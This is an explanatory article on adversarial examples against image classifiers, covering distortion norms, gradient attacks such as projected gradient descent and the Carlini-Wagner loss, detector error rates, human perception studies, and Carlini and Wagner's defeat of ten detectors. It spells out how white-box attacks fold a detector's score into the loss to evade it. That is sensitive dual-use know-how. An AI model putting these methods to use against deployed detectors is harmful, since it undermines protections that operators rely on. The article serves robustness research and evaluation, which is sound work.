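# Why adversarial examples are hard to detect: small perturbations, white-box attacks and the Carlini and Wagner critique

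## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that the model labels correctly until an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. The model then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich". A detector is a test that tries to recognise and reject such inputs. Researchers began to propose detectors in greater numbers in 2016 and 2017, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

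### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), each usually running from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. The classifier, in this field nearly always a neural network, passes the list through layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the answer. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 4.1, 3.8 and −2.0, the classifier answers "cat", and an attacker who wants "dog" has to close the gap of 0.3 between the top two logits.

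The attacker's main tool is the gradient. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

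Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to argue that tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in the output. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, which is large for images, even though no single value changes by more than ε. This explanation is not settled. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, relay the objection that the model's ordinary output also grows with n, so the effect relative to that output need not grow.

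### Measuring the change

Carlini and Wagner call an input natural if somebody created it without hostile intent, as with the pictures in an ordinary test set. Given a natural input x that the classifier labels correctly, an untargeted adversarial example is an input close to x that receives any other label. A targeted one receives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts as success. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) put the difference at about an order of magnitude. They use targeted attacks because a defence that fails against these will also fail against untargeted ones.

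The perturbation is the difference between an adversarial example and the natural input it came from. Its size, called the distortion, is how we measure closeness. The two most common measures are L2 distance and L-infinity distance. L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value.

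An image has four grey pixels with values (100, 150, 200, 50). Altering it to (103, 146, 200, 50) changes the pixels by 3, −4, 0 and 0, so the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the L-infinity distance is 4. Altering the original to (104, 146, 204, 46) instead changes every pixel by 4, so the L-infinity distance is still 4 but the L2 distance is √64 = 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, these distances are divided by 255, which is why papers state L-infinity distortions as fractions such as 8/255.

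The budget, ε, is the largest distortion a test allows. It stands in for the requirement that the picture's true content stay the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may have no reason to keep every pixel within a fixed range. They defend the budget as a well-defined first test, arguing that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

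Research on adversarial examples often uses three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with a thousand classes in its standard form, and researchers commonly scale its images to 224 by 224. Image size matters when comparing distortions. Changing every value by 3/255 produces an L2 distance of about 0.33 on an MNIST digit and about 4.6 on an ImageNet photograph.

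### Searching inside a budget

An attacker with a fixed budget wants the most damaging image that the budget permits. Trying them all is hopeless. With an L-infinity budget of 4 grey levels, each pixel can take nine values, which makes 6,561 versions of the four-pixel image and 9 to the power 784 versions of an MNIST digit. So the attacker follows the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, moving every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

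xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each pixel.

In the earlier example of (100, 150, 200, 50), with a budget of 4, a step of 3 and gradient signs of +, −, +, −, one step gives (103, 147, 203, 47). A second step would give (106, 144, 206, 44), which the projection pulls back to (104, 146, 204, 46). After that, a pixel moves only if the sign of its gradient changes. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step, so that the loss for the target falls.

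*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used the same loop of gradient step and projection before this formula existed, to get malicious PDF files past a malware classifier. A second family of attacks fixes no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues searched this way, and so do Carlini and Wagner, which is why many of their results are average distortions.

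A failed search for an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient searches from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that gradient search seldom misses nearby points with much higher loss, though they grant that isolated ones may exist. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so a defence's measured strength is only its strength against the attacks people have tried.

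Attackers sometimes don't need the victim model's gradient, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six small MNIST models and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Random noise with a larger average size than the adversarial perturbations caused no errors in the two ordinary multi-layer networks among the six.

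### From correcting to rejecting

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarial examples correctly. The direct method is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples with their correct labels into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on examples from their own one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though the network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Stronger attacks then defeated most of the proposed defences. Metzen and colleagues wrote in early 2017 that some of the newest attacks had no known effective countermeasure, and Carlini and Wagner judged that no defence to date had classified adversarial examples correctly.

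Mądry and colleagues did better in the same year by training against projected gradient descent. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Against the strongest attacks they tried, it was 89 per cent on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure was encouraging, but the CIFAR-10 classifier still got more than half the pictures wrong under attack, when ordinary classifiers scored above 90 per cent on natural images. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described robustness to small bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that was still "largely unsolved".

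Rejecting adversarial examples looked easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to answer yes or no and need not work out what the original picture showed. Metzen and colleagues also had a practical use in mind, since a partly autonomous machine that detects tampering can switch off its autonomy and call for a human. Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, where natural images almost never fall. If so, a detector might learn to recognise the pockets. But Metzen and colleagues also acknowledge the intuition that a perturbation nobody can see ought to be hard to detect. In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that detection and correct classification are closer in difficulty than researchers had hoped.

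### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each input, and a higher score usually means stronger evidence of tampering. The defender picks a threshold, and the detector rejects every input that scores above it. Metzen and colleagues, for instance, attach a small second network to an inner layer of the classifier and train this network on natural images and their adversarial versions. They interpret its output, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the input is adversarial.

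A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it rejects. Suppose five natural images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five adversarial ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 catches four of the five attacks and rejects one natural image, for a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 accepts all the natural images but misses a second attack. Lowering it to 0.32 catches every attack but rejects two natural images.

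The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. It is 0.88 in the example, and random guessing would give 0.5. A detector with a good AUC can still be useless, because few defenders can tolerate the high false positive rates in the right-hand part of the curve. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a service that receives a million natural pictures a day would reject 10,000 of them.

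For this reason defenders commonly set the threshold from natural images alone. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set it at the 95th percentile of natural scores, which fixes the false positive rate near 5 per cent. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, allow far fewer false positives. Their detector works alongside CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. They set the threshold on 50,000 natural ImageNet pictures and add a second check that can cancel an alarm. The detector rejected 27 of another 100,000 natural pictures and caught 99.97 per cent of 3,066 attacks that had turned a correct label into a wrong one.

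These numbers are excellent, but the attackers in the experiment tried only to fool the classifier, not to keep the detector's score down as well.

### Three attackers

Researchers should therefore state what the attacker knows when they report any result. Biggio and colleagues distinguished attackers with perfect knowledge from those with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner adapted this scheme to detectors and added a third kind of attacker, who knows nothing about the defence.

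The *unaware attacker*, whom Carlini and Wagner call "zero-knowledge", does not know that a detector exists. This attacker makes adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and the detector succeeds if it rejects them.

The *white-box attacker* knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including their parameters. To succeed, the attacker must alter an image so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, or the chosen label in a targeted attack, and the detector accepts it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the bypass rate, which is the share of classifier-fooling examples that the detector accepts. The natural way to raise this rate is to add the detector's score to the loss, so that the gradient search targets the classifier and the detector together. This is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence after that defence is fixed.

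The *limited-knowledge attacker* knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it and relies on the resulting examples transferring to the real detector. Success is judged on the real detector, by the same criterion as for the white-box attacker. Where the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker the classifier and hide only the detector, to measure how much security the detector adds.

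If unaware attackers succeed, better-informed ones can do the same, and if no white-box attack can succeed, no limited-knowledge attack can either. Carlini and Wagner therefore find the limited-knowledge test interesting only where the unaware attacker has failed and the white-box attacker has succeeded. This reasoning holds for attackers, but not necessarily for particular attacks. Some defences disrupt the gradients that a white-box search relies on without removing the adversarial examples, and an attacker who instead queries the model and uses its answers may find examples that the gradient search missed.

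The terms for what an attacker knows can mislead readers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to mean several different things. Wan and Yang accurately say that their attacker has "white-box access", but this access is to the classifier, and the attacker is unaware of the detector.

Researchers disagree about how much a defender should assume the attacker knows. Metzen and colleagues call access to the detector a strong assumption, because a system often has to show users its classifications but can keep the detector's output internal. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, also describes perfect knowledge as unlikely in practice, but uses it to set an upper bound on the damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle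 from cryptography and argue that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender therefore cannot rely on keeping the design secret, but may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

They call withstanding an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests a defence will withstand any other attacker. Carlini and Wagner had included the unaware attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against it. By 2019 they regretted not having made this explicit, and they discouraged others from citing their paper to justify tests against such an attacker.

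## Measurements of how small the changes are, and who or what can see them

Researchers mostly publish distortions as L2 distances averaged over many pictures. A figure such as 0.169 means little until one converts it into grey levels, the 256 steps that an ordinary image file can store for each value. (A "level" here is one step in any value, including those of a colour picture.)

### From distances to grey levels

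A perturbation that changes each of n values by the same amount c has an L2 length of c√n. Dividing a published L2 distance by √n therefore gives the change per value, assuming the attacker spread it evenly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is 55.4. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 distance of 0.169 to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, with values on a scale of width 1. That is 0.169 / 55.4 = 0.003 per value, or 0.78 of a grey level. The other figures below use the same conversion.

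| Target of Carlini and Wagner's attack | Values per picture | Mean L2 distance | Even change per value, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier alone | 3,072 | 0.169 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier and a detector | 3,072 | 0.227 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, classifier alone | 784 | 2.05 | 18.7 |
| MNIST, classifier and a detector | 784 | 3.81 | 34.7 |

Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered CIFAR-10 pictures from the originals, whether or not the detector was in place. On MNIST, they estimate that people begin to notice the changes at a distortion of about 3.81.

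Assuming an even spread is only a convention. An L2 distance of 0.169 could also be a change of 43 levels to a single value, or of 4.3 levels to each of a hundred values. An attacker who minimises L2 distance will make larger changes where the gradient is larger.

### Rounding to whole levels

An image file stores pixel values as whole levels, but a gradient search returns fractions, so an attacker who wants to post a picture online has to round it. Rounding turns a change of 0.78 levels to every value into a change of 1, which raises the L2 distance from 0.169 to 0.217. It reduces a change of 0.4 levels to every value to zero, leaving the original picture. Most perturbations mix larger and smaller changes, and rounding then acts like extra noise of about 0.29 levels per value (1/√12, the standard deviation of an error equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½). This noise is 1.5 per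 cent of a change of 18.7 levels, but 37 per cent of a change of 0.78 levels.

Carlini and Wagner had encountered the rounding problem in an earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Rounding rarely mattered for a one-step attack that changed pixel values by a tenth of their range, but they had to account for it in their own attacks, which made much smaller changes. They rounded each value to the nearest level, repaired the attack where necessary by changing one pixel value at a time, and counted successes only on the rounded images.

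Many others did not take this care. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 public attack tools and found that 14 succeeded less often after the researchers converted the output to whole levels. The success rate fell by more than 50 per cent for eight of the tools, and in the worst cases it fell from 100 to 10 per cent. Part of the reason is that an attack looking for the smallest change stops just past the point where the label flips, so a slight disturbance can flip it back. The method of rounding matters too. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, note that attackers who round at all typically drop the fraction, which turns 100.8 into 100 and erases a change of +0.8.

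A very small published distortion may therefore be too fine for an ordinary image file to store. In the field's best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to label a picture of a panda "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this perturbation is smaller than one brightness level, so a standard 8-bit PNG file can't store it.

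### Why so small a change is enough

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how changes of this size can add up. Let g be the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog", so that the answer is "cat" as long as g is above zero, and suppose that g is linear with weights w₁ to wₙ. Within an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker lowers g most by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight, and the drop is

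ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A perturbation with an L2 norm of at most R can lower a linear classifier's score by at most R times the L2 norm of the weights. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) covers perturbations limited by any Lp norm, for which the bound uses the dual norm Lq of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has g = 0.3, the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example, and every weight is +0.5 or −0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. Moving all 3,072 values by one level in the right directions lowers g by 3,072 × 0.5 / 255 = 6.0, twenty times what the attacker needs. Changing only 154 of the values (5 per cent) by one level each is enough. If each value instead moves one level in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The change in g then has a standard deviation of 0.5 / 255 × √3,072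 = 0.11, and the label changes from "cat" to "dog" about three times in a thousand. With the same weights on a picture of ImageNet size (150,528 values), one level in the right directions moves g by 295, while random noise moves it by about 0.76.

Whether the number of pixels explains adversarial examples depends on how g varies across natural pictures. If pixel values varied independently, natural variation in g would grow as √n, and the attacker's shift would outgrow it. But neighbouring pixels get lighter and darker together, and training favours weights that respond to such patterns. Natural variation in g can then grow as fast as n, so the attacker gains nothing from extra pixels. This is the main point of the objection that Metzen and colleagues relay. The arithmetic also applies only approximately to neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weights, because a network is close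 to linear only over short distances.

### Invisible to people, undetectable by machine

People often confuse invisible changes with undetectable ones. A change is invisible if people don't notice it under some viewing conditions. Calling it undetectable is a far stronger claim, because it means that no test a computer could run on the numbers would reveal it.

Suppose that a camera stored only even values. Adding one level to a few thousand of them would be invisible to anybody, and a program could find the change at once by looking for odd numbers. Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, relies on subtler regularities of this kind, such as the usual differences between neighbouring pixels, and it can find changes that no eye sees. (Researchers have built a detector of adversarial examples on it, which Bryniarski and colleagues got past.)

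People sometimes notice changes that a model misses. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people judge pictures from six attacks with no norm budget. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. People could tell the altered pictures from real ones for all six attacks, but GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that the researchers tried as a cheap first screen, consistently flagged the pictures from only four. As Elsayed and colleagues stress, the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require invisibility, which an attacker may or may not care about.

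### Why smallness still hurts a detector

Small perturbations are hard to detect, even though a computer can easily find some changes that people can't see, because the defender receives only the altered picture and cannot subtract the original from it. Natural pictures differ from one another by far more than the perturbation, and the defender doesn't know the direction of the attacker's change.

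An idealised test shows the effect of each of these. Suppose a natural input consists of n independent values, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The attacker may add a perturbation of L2 length R, and the defender has to decide whether they did from the resulting input alone.

If the defender knows the direction of the perturbation, the best test measures how far the input extends along it. This measurement has mean 0 for natural inputs and mean R for altered ones, with standard deviation σ for both. With the threshold at R/2, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks are equal, and both fall to 5 per cent when R reaches 3.3σ, regardless of the number of pixels.

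If the perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction, the defender can do no better than compute the input's squared length. For natural inputs, this has mean nσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2n), and the perturbation raises the mean by R². The defender can detect the rise only when R² is comparable to σ²√(2n), so R must be of the order of σn^(1/4). For error rates of 5 per cent, R must be about 16σ for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 43σ for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528. A defender who has narrowed the direction down to a thousand unrelated candidates can check them all and detect a perturbation of only about 5.5σ.

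Carlini and Wagner's perturbation of 0.169 has a total length of 43 levels. If natural values varied independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels, that length would be 0.86 standard deviations. Even a defender who knew the perturbation's exact direction would be wrong a third of the time. Without knowing the direction, the defender would be about as accurate as random guessing.

Perturbations are easier to detect in real pictures than in this case, because the pixel values are not independent. A defender can predict most pixels fairly well from their neighbours and run the test on the prediction errors. If those errors had a standard deviation of 2 levels, and subtracting the predictions left the perturbation unchanged, its length would be about 21σ, enough to detect it even in an unknown direction. Steganalysis uses the same kind of regularity. Detection therefore depends mainly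 on the perturbation's size relative to the natural variation in whatever quantity the detector measures, rather than on its absolute size.

An attacker who knows which quantity the detector measures can shift the perturbation into directions where natural pictures vary more, though this usually adds some distortion. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector follows the classifier's gradient. A detector trained on examples of such attacks can learn what they have in common, which partly reveals the direction of the perturbation. Pooling many pictures should also help the defender, but a two-sample test that Carlini and Wagner ran on whole sets of adversarial pictures failed to detect them.

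### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of the 68 people enrolled, 42 passed all the attention checks and were kept. On the macaw, the median participant noticed a perturbation in the direction of a projected gradient descent attack at an L2 distance of 1,049 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 2.0 levels for each of the photograph's 268,203 values. Participants did not notice a uniform loss of contrast, made by brightening dark values and darkening bright ones, until it reached about 8.5 levels. They had an advantage over most real viewers because they saw the original first and could go back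 to it.

Other experimenters got very different results when they asked people to pick out pictures altered at the budgets attackers commonly use. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed. People did poorly at L-infinity budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted a majority of the altered pictures from 4/255 and over 80 per cent at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful.

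In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed portraits side by side and could answer "first", "second" or "the same". They were right 35 per cent of the time when the perturbation was 4/255 and 60.8 per cent of the time when it was 8/255, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The lowest rates come from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that take both pictures and text. Participants looked through 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures and flagged 42 per cent of the perturbed ones at 16/255 and 27.4 per cent at 8/255.

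At the same nominal budget of 8/255, people caught over 80 per cent of the altered pictures in one study and about a quarter in another. The studies used different attacks and photographs, and the share of altered pictures was four in five in Redgrave and Czajka's study but half in the 2026 study. A person who sees mostly altered pictures may become readier to answer "perturbed", so a detection rate for people, like one for machines, means little without the false positive rate. All the participants also knew that they were looking for tampering, so the rates are weak evidence of what someone with no reason for suspicion would notice.

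People can also respond to a perturbation that they would dismiss as noise. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks at once and could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, enough for people to see. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which leaves its size unchanged but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. When the picture showed something from neither class, such as an airplane, they chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

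*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points between upright and flipped perturbations. When the cat and dog task was repeated without a time limit, people still made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (13.5 against 8.9 per cent), so some of the effect may come from the perturbation covering up telling details.

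Their later experiments avoid this problem. In one, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked. One copy was perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards one such as "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. With a budget of 2 levels, they chose the copy perturbed towards the class in the question on 52 per cent of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose that copy on 85.3 per cent. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and people were not just choosing the clearer copy, because their answers for the same pair changed with the question. But the experiment measures influence on people's choices, and a person may lean towards one copy without being able to say what differs.

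This evidence is not enough to support claims that people and networks see adversarial images alike. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can anticipate the labels machines give to such images, even ones that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Both papers deal mostly with conspicuous images, so they tell us less about small perturbations.

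### What norms leave out

Sen and colleagues found that 27 of 32 papers they surveyed measured attacks with pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues tested that assumption for all Lp norms at once by changing 288 red values of the cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. When all 288 values change by the same amount a, the Lp length is a times 288 to the power 1/p, wherever the values are. If any Lp norm matched perception, people would therefore notice both kinds of change at the same a. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the one around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can account for this difference, though L3 came closest to people's judgements overall.

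Norms can also differ more drastically from what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation is almost impossible to see but produces a large distance. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by 255 levels. Conversely, two pictures can be a small distance apart and show different things. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives an MNIST "7" and "9" that are 3.21 apart in L2 distance. This is less than the mean distortion of 3.81 that Carlini and Wagner needed against one of the MNIST detectors, and their altered digits still looked like the originals with some noise added.

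Even with the same norm and budget, some attacks are more visible than others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a second experiment in which ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84 per cent of the pictures from one attack, 54 per cent from another, and about 30 per cent from each of the remaining two. Since everyone had to choose half of the pictures, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice the perturbations unprompted.

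Researchers disagree about whether attacks that ignore norm limits can go unnoticed. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports that viewers liked recoloured and retextured pictures about as well as the originals, despite large L-infinity distances. Fazlija and colleagues consider earlier studies of this kind inadequate because the studies typically lacked safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants were needed. They asked people to rate how modified pictures looked, and counted an attack as imperceptible only if the average ratings for altered and real pictures differed by at most 0.2. None of the six attacks they tested met this standard.

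A measure of distance fitted to human judgement might replace the norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one called LPIPS, which compares how a trained network's inner layers respond to the two pictures. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible people found adversarial examples. But a distance taken from a network can also mislead, because adversarial perturbations are built to change a network's inner values. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of a different network, using perturbations of the macaw that people found just noticeable. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for perturbations made by projected gradient descent.

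## Attack experiments: ten detectors against an attacker who knew them

An attacker who knows what a detector measures should be able to keep that measurement looking normal by accepting some extra distortion. Carlini and Wagner measured this extra distortion for ten detectors. They took the detectors from the first seven papers that proposed ways of detecting adversarial examples, so they did not pick out weak ones. They tested each detector against a white-box attacker and compared the mean L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find with and without the detector.

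### What the detectors looked for

Each detector relies on a property that its designers expected adversarial examples to have and natural pictures to lack. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that some difference must exist, because a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed the same distribution as its training data. This may hold for the output of one fixed attack, but it does not show how large the difference is or whether it remains when the attacker changes method. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that natural pictures lie close to a low-dimensional surface (a "manifold") within the space of all possible pictures. A perturbation that changes nothing meaningful must then push a picture off this surface.

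The other five papers came from Metzen and colleagues; Zhitao Gong and colleagues; Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues; Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel; and Xin Li and Fuxin Li. Three of the ten detectors use principal component analysis, which describes a picture as a mixture of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much natural pictures vary along each.

| Type | Designers | Method |
|---|---|---|
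| Second network | Grosse and colleagues | Retrain the classifier with an extra class, "adversarial" |
| Second network | Gong and colleagues | Train a separate network to tell natural from adversarial pictures |
| Second network | Metzen and colleagues | Attach a small network to the classifier's inner layers |
| Principal components | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Look for unusual weight on the components that natural pictures use least |
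| Principal components | Bhagoji and colleagues | Let the classifier use only the first few components |
| Principal components | Li and Li | Test the components of inner-layer values with a chain of linear classifiers |
| Distribution test | Grosse and colleagues | Compare a whole set of pictures with a set of natural ones |
| Distribution test | Feinman and colleagues | Measure how close a picture's inner-layer values are to those of training pictures |
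| Randomness | Feinman and colleagues | Run the picture through randomly thinned copies of the network and measure how much they disagree |
| Blurring | Li and Li | Average every 3 by 3 block of pixels before classifying |

Bhagoji's method and the blur alter the classifier's input in the hope that the classifier will then label it correctly. Neither rejects any inputs, so an attacker only has to fool the classifier with this change in place.

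### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on one that they had published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attacker starts from a picture x, chooses a target class t, and looks for the closest picture x′ that the classifier labels t. Gradient search can't use the condition "labelled t" directly, because a label changes all at once. The attack replaces the condition with a loss ℓ that falls gradually as the picture approaches the target class, and it minimises

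‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the first term is the squared L2 distance and c is a positive constant. The loss compares logits:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, so the difference is how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. The earlier picture had logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck", so the difference is 0.3 if the target is "dog". The confidence κ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0 the loss becomes flat as soon as "dog" draws level, and with κ = 2 it keeps falling until "dog" leads by 2. Once the loss is flat, only the distance term still has a slope, and minimizing it moves the picture back towards the original.

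The search also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack expresses each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w.

The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to distance. Suppose the target class starts m behind the leading class, and the gap shrinks by g for each unit of distance from the original picture. At distance r, the total is r² + c(m − gr), which is smallest at r = cg/2. The gap closes at r = m/g, so the search reaches an adversarial example only if c is at least 2m/g². With m = 6 and g = 3, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 2, and c must be at least 1.33. At c = 1 the search stops at a distance of 1.5, with the target still 1.5 behind. At c = 2 it stops at a distance of 2, where the loss no longer falls.

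In this straight-line case, any c above 1.33 gives the same answer. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow the steepest fall in the loss, regardless of distance, and the attack ends at an adversarial example farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. If 1 fails and 2 succeeds, they try 1.5, then 1.25 if 1.5 succeeds. When they compared loss functions in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5 per cent of what the best c could achieve, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses the same kind of search, and stops if c passes a preset ceiling.

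### Why the loss uses logits

The attack fails much more often if the loss compares softmax probabilities instead of logits, even though the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST attacks, including the gap between logits and the same gap between probabilities. With a randomly chosen target class, the logit version always succeeded and the probability version succeeded 44 per cent of the time. With the hardest target for each picture, the figures were 100 and 18 per cent.

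The difference comes from the slope of the softmax function. With two classes, a target that trails by 14 logits has a probability of about one in a million, and as the gap starts to close, that probability rises at a rate of only about one millionth per logit. When the two classes are level, the rate is a quarter per logit. Along a straight line from a natural picture to an adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost steadily, so its probability stays flat for most of the way and then rises sharply.

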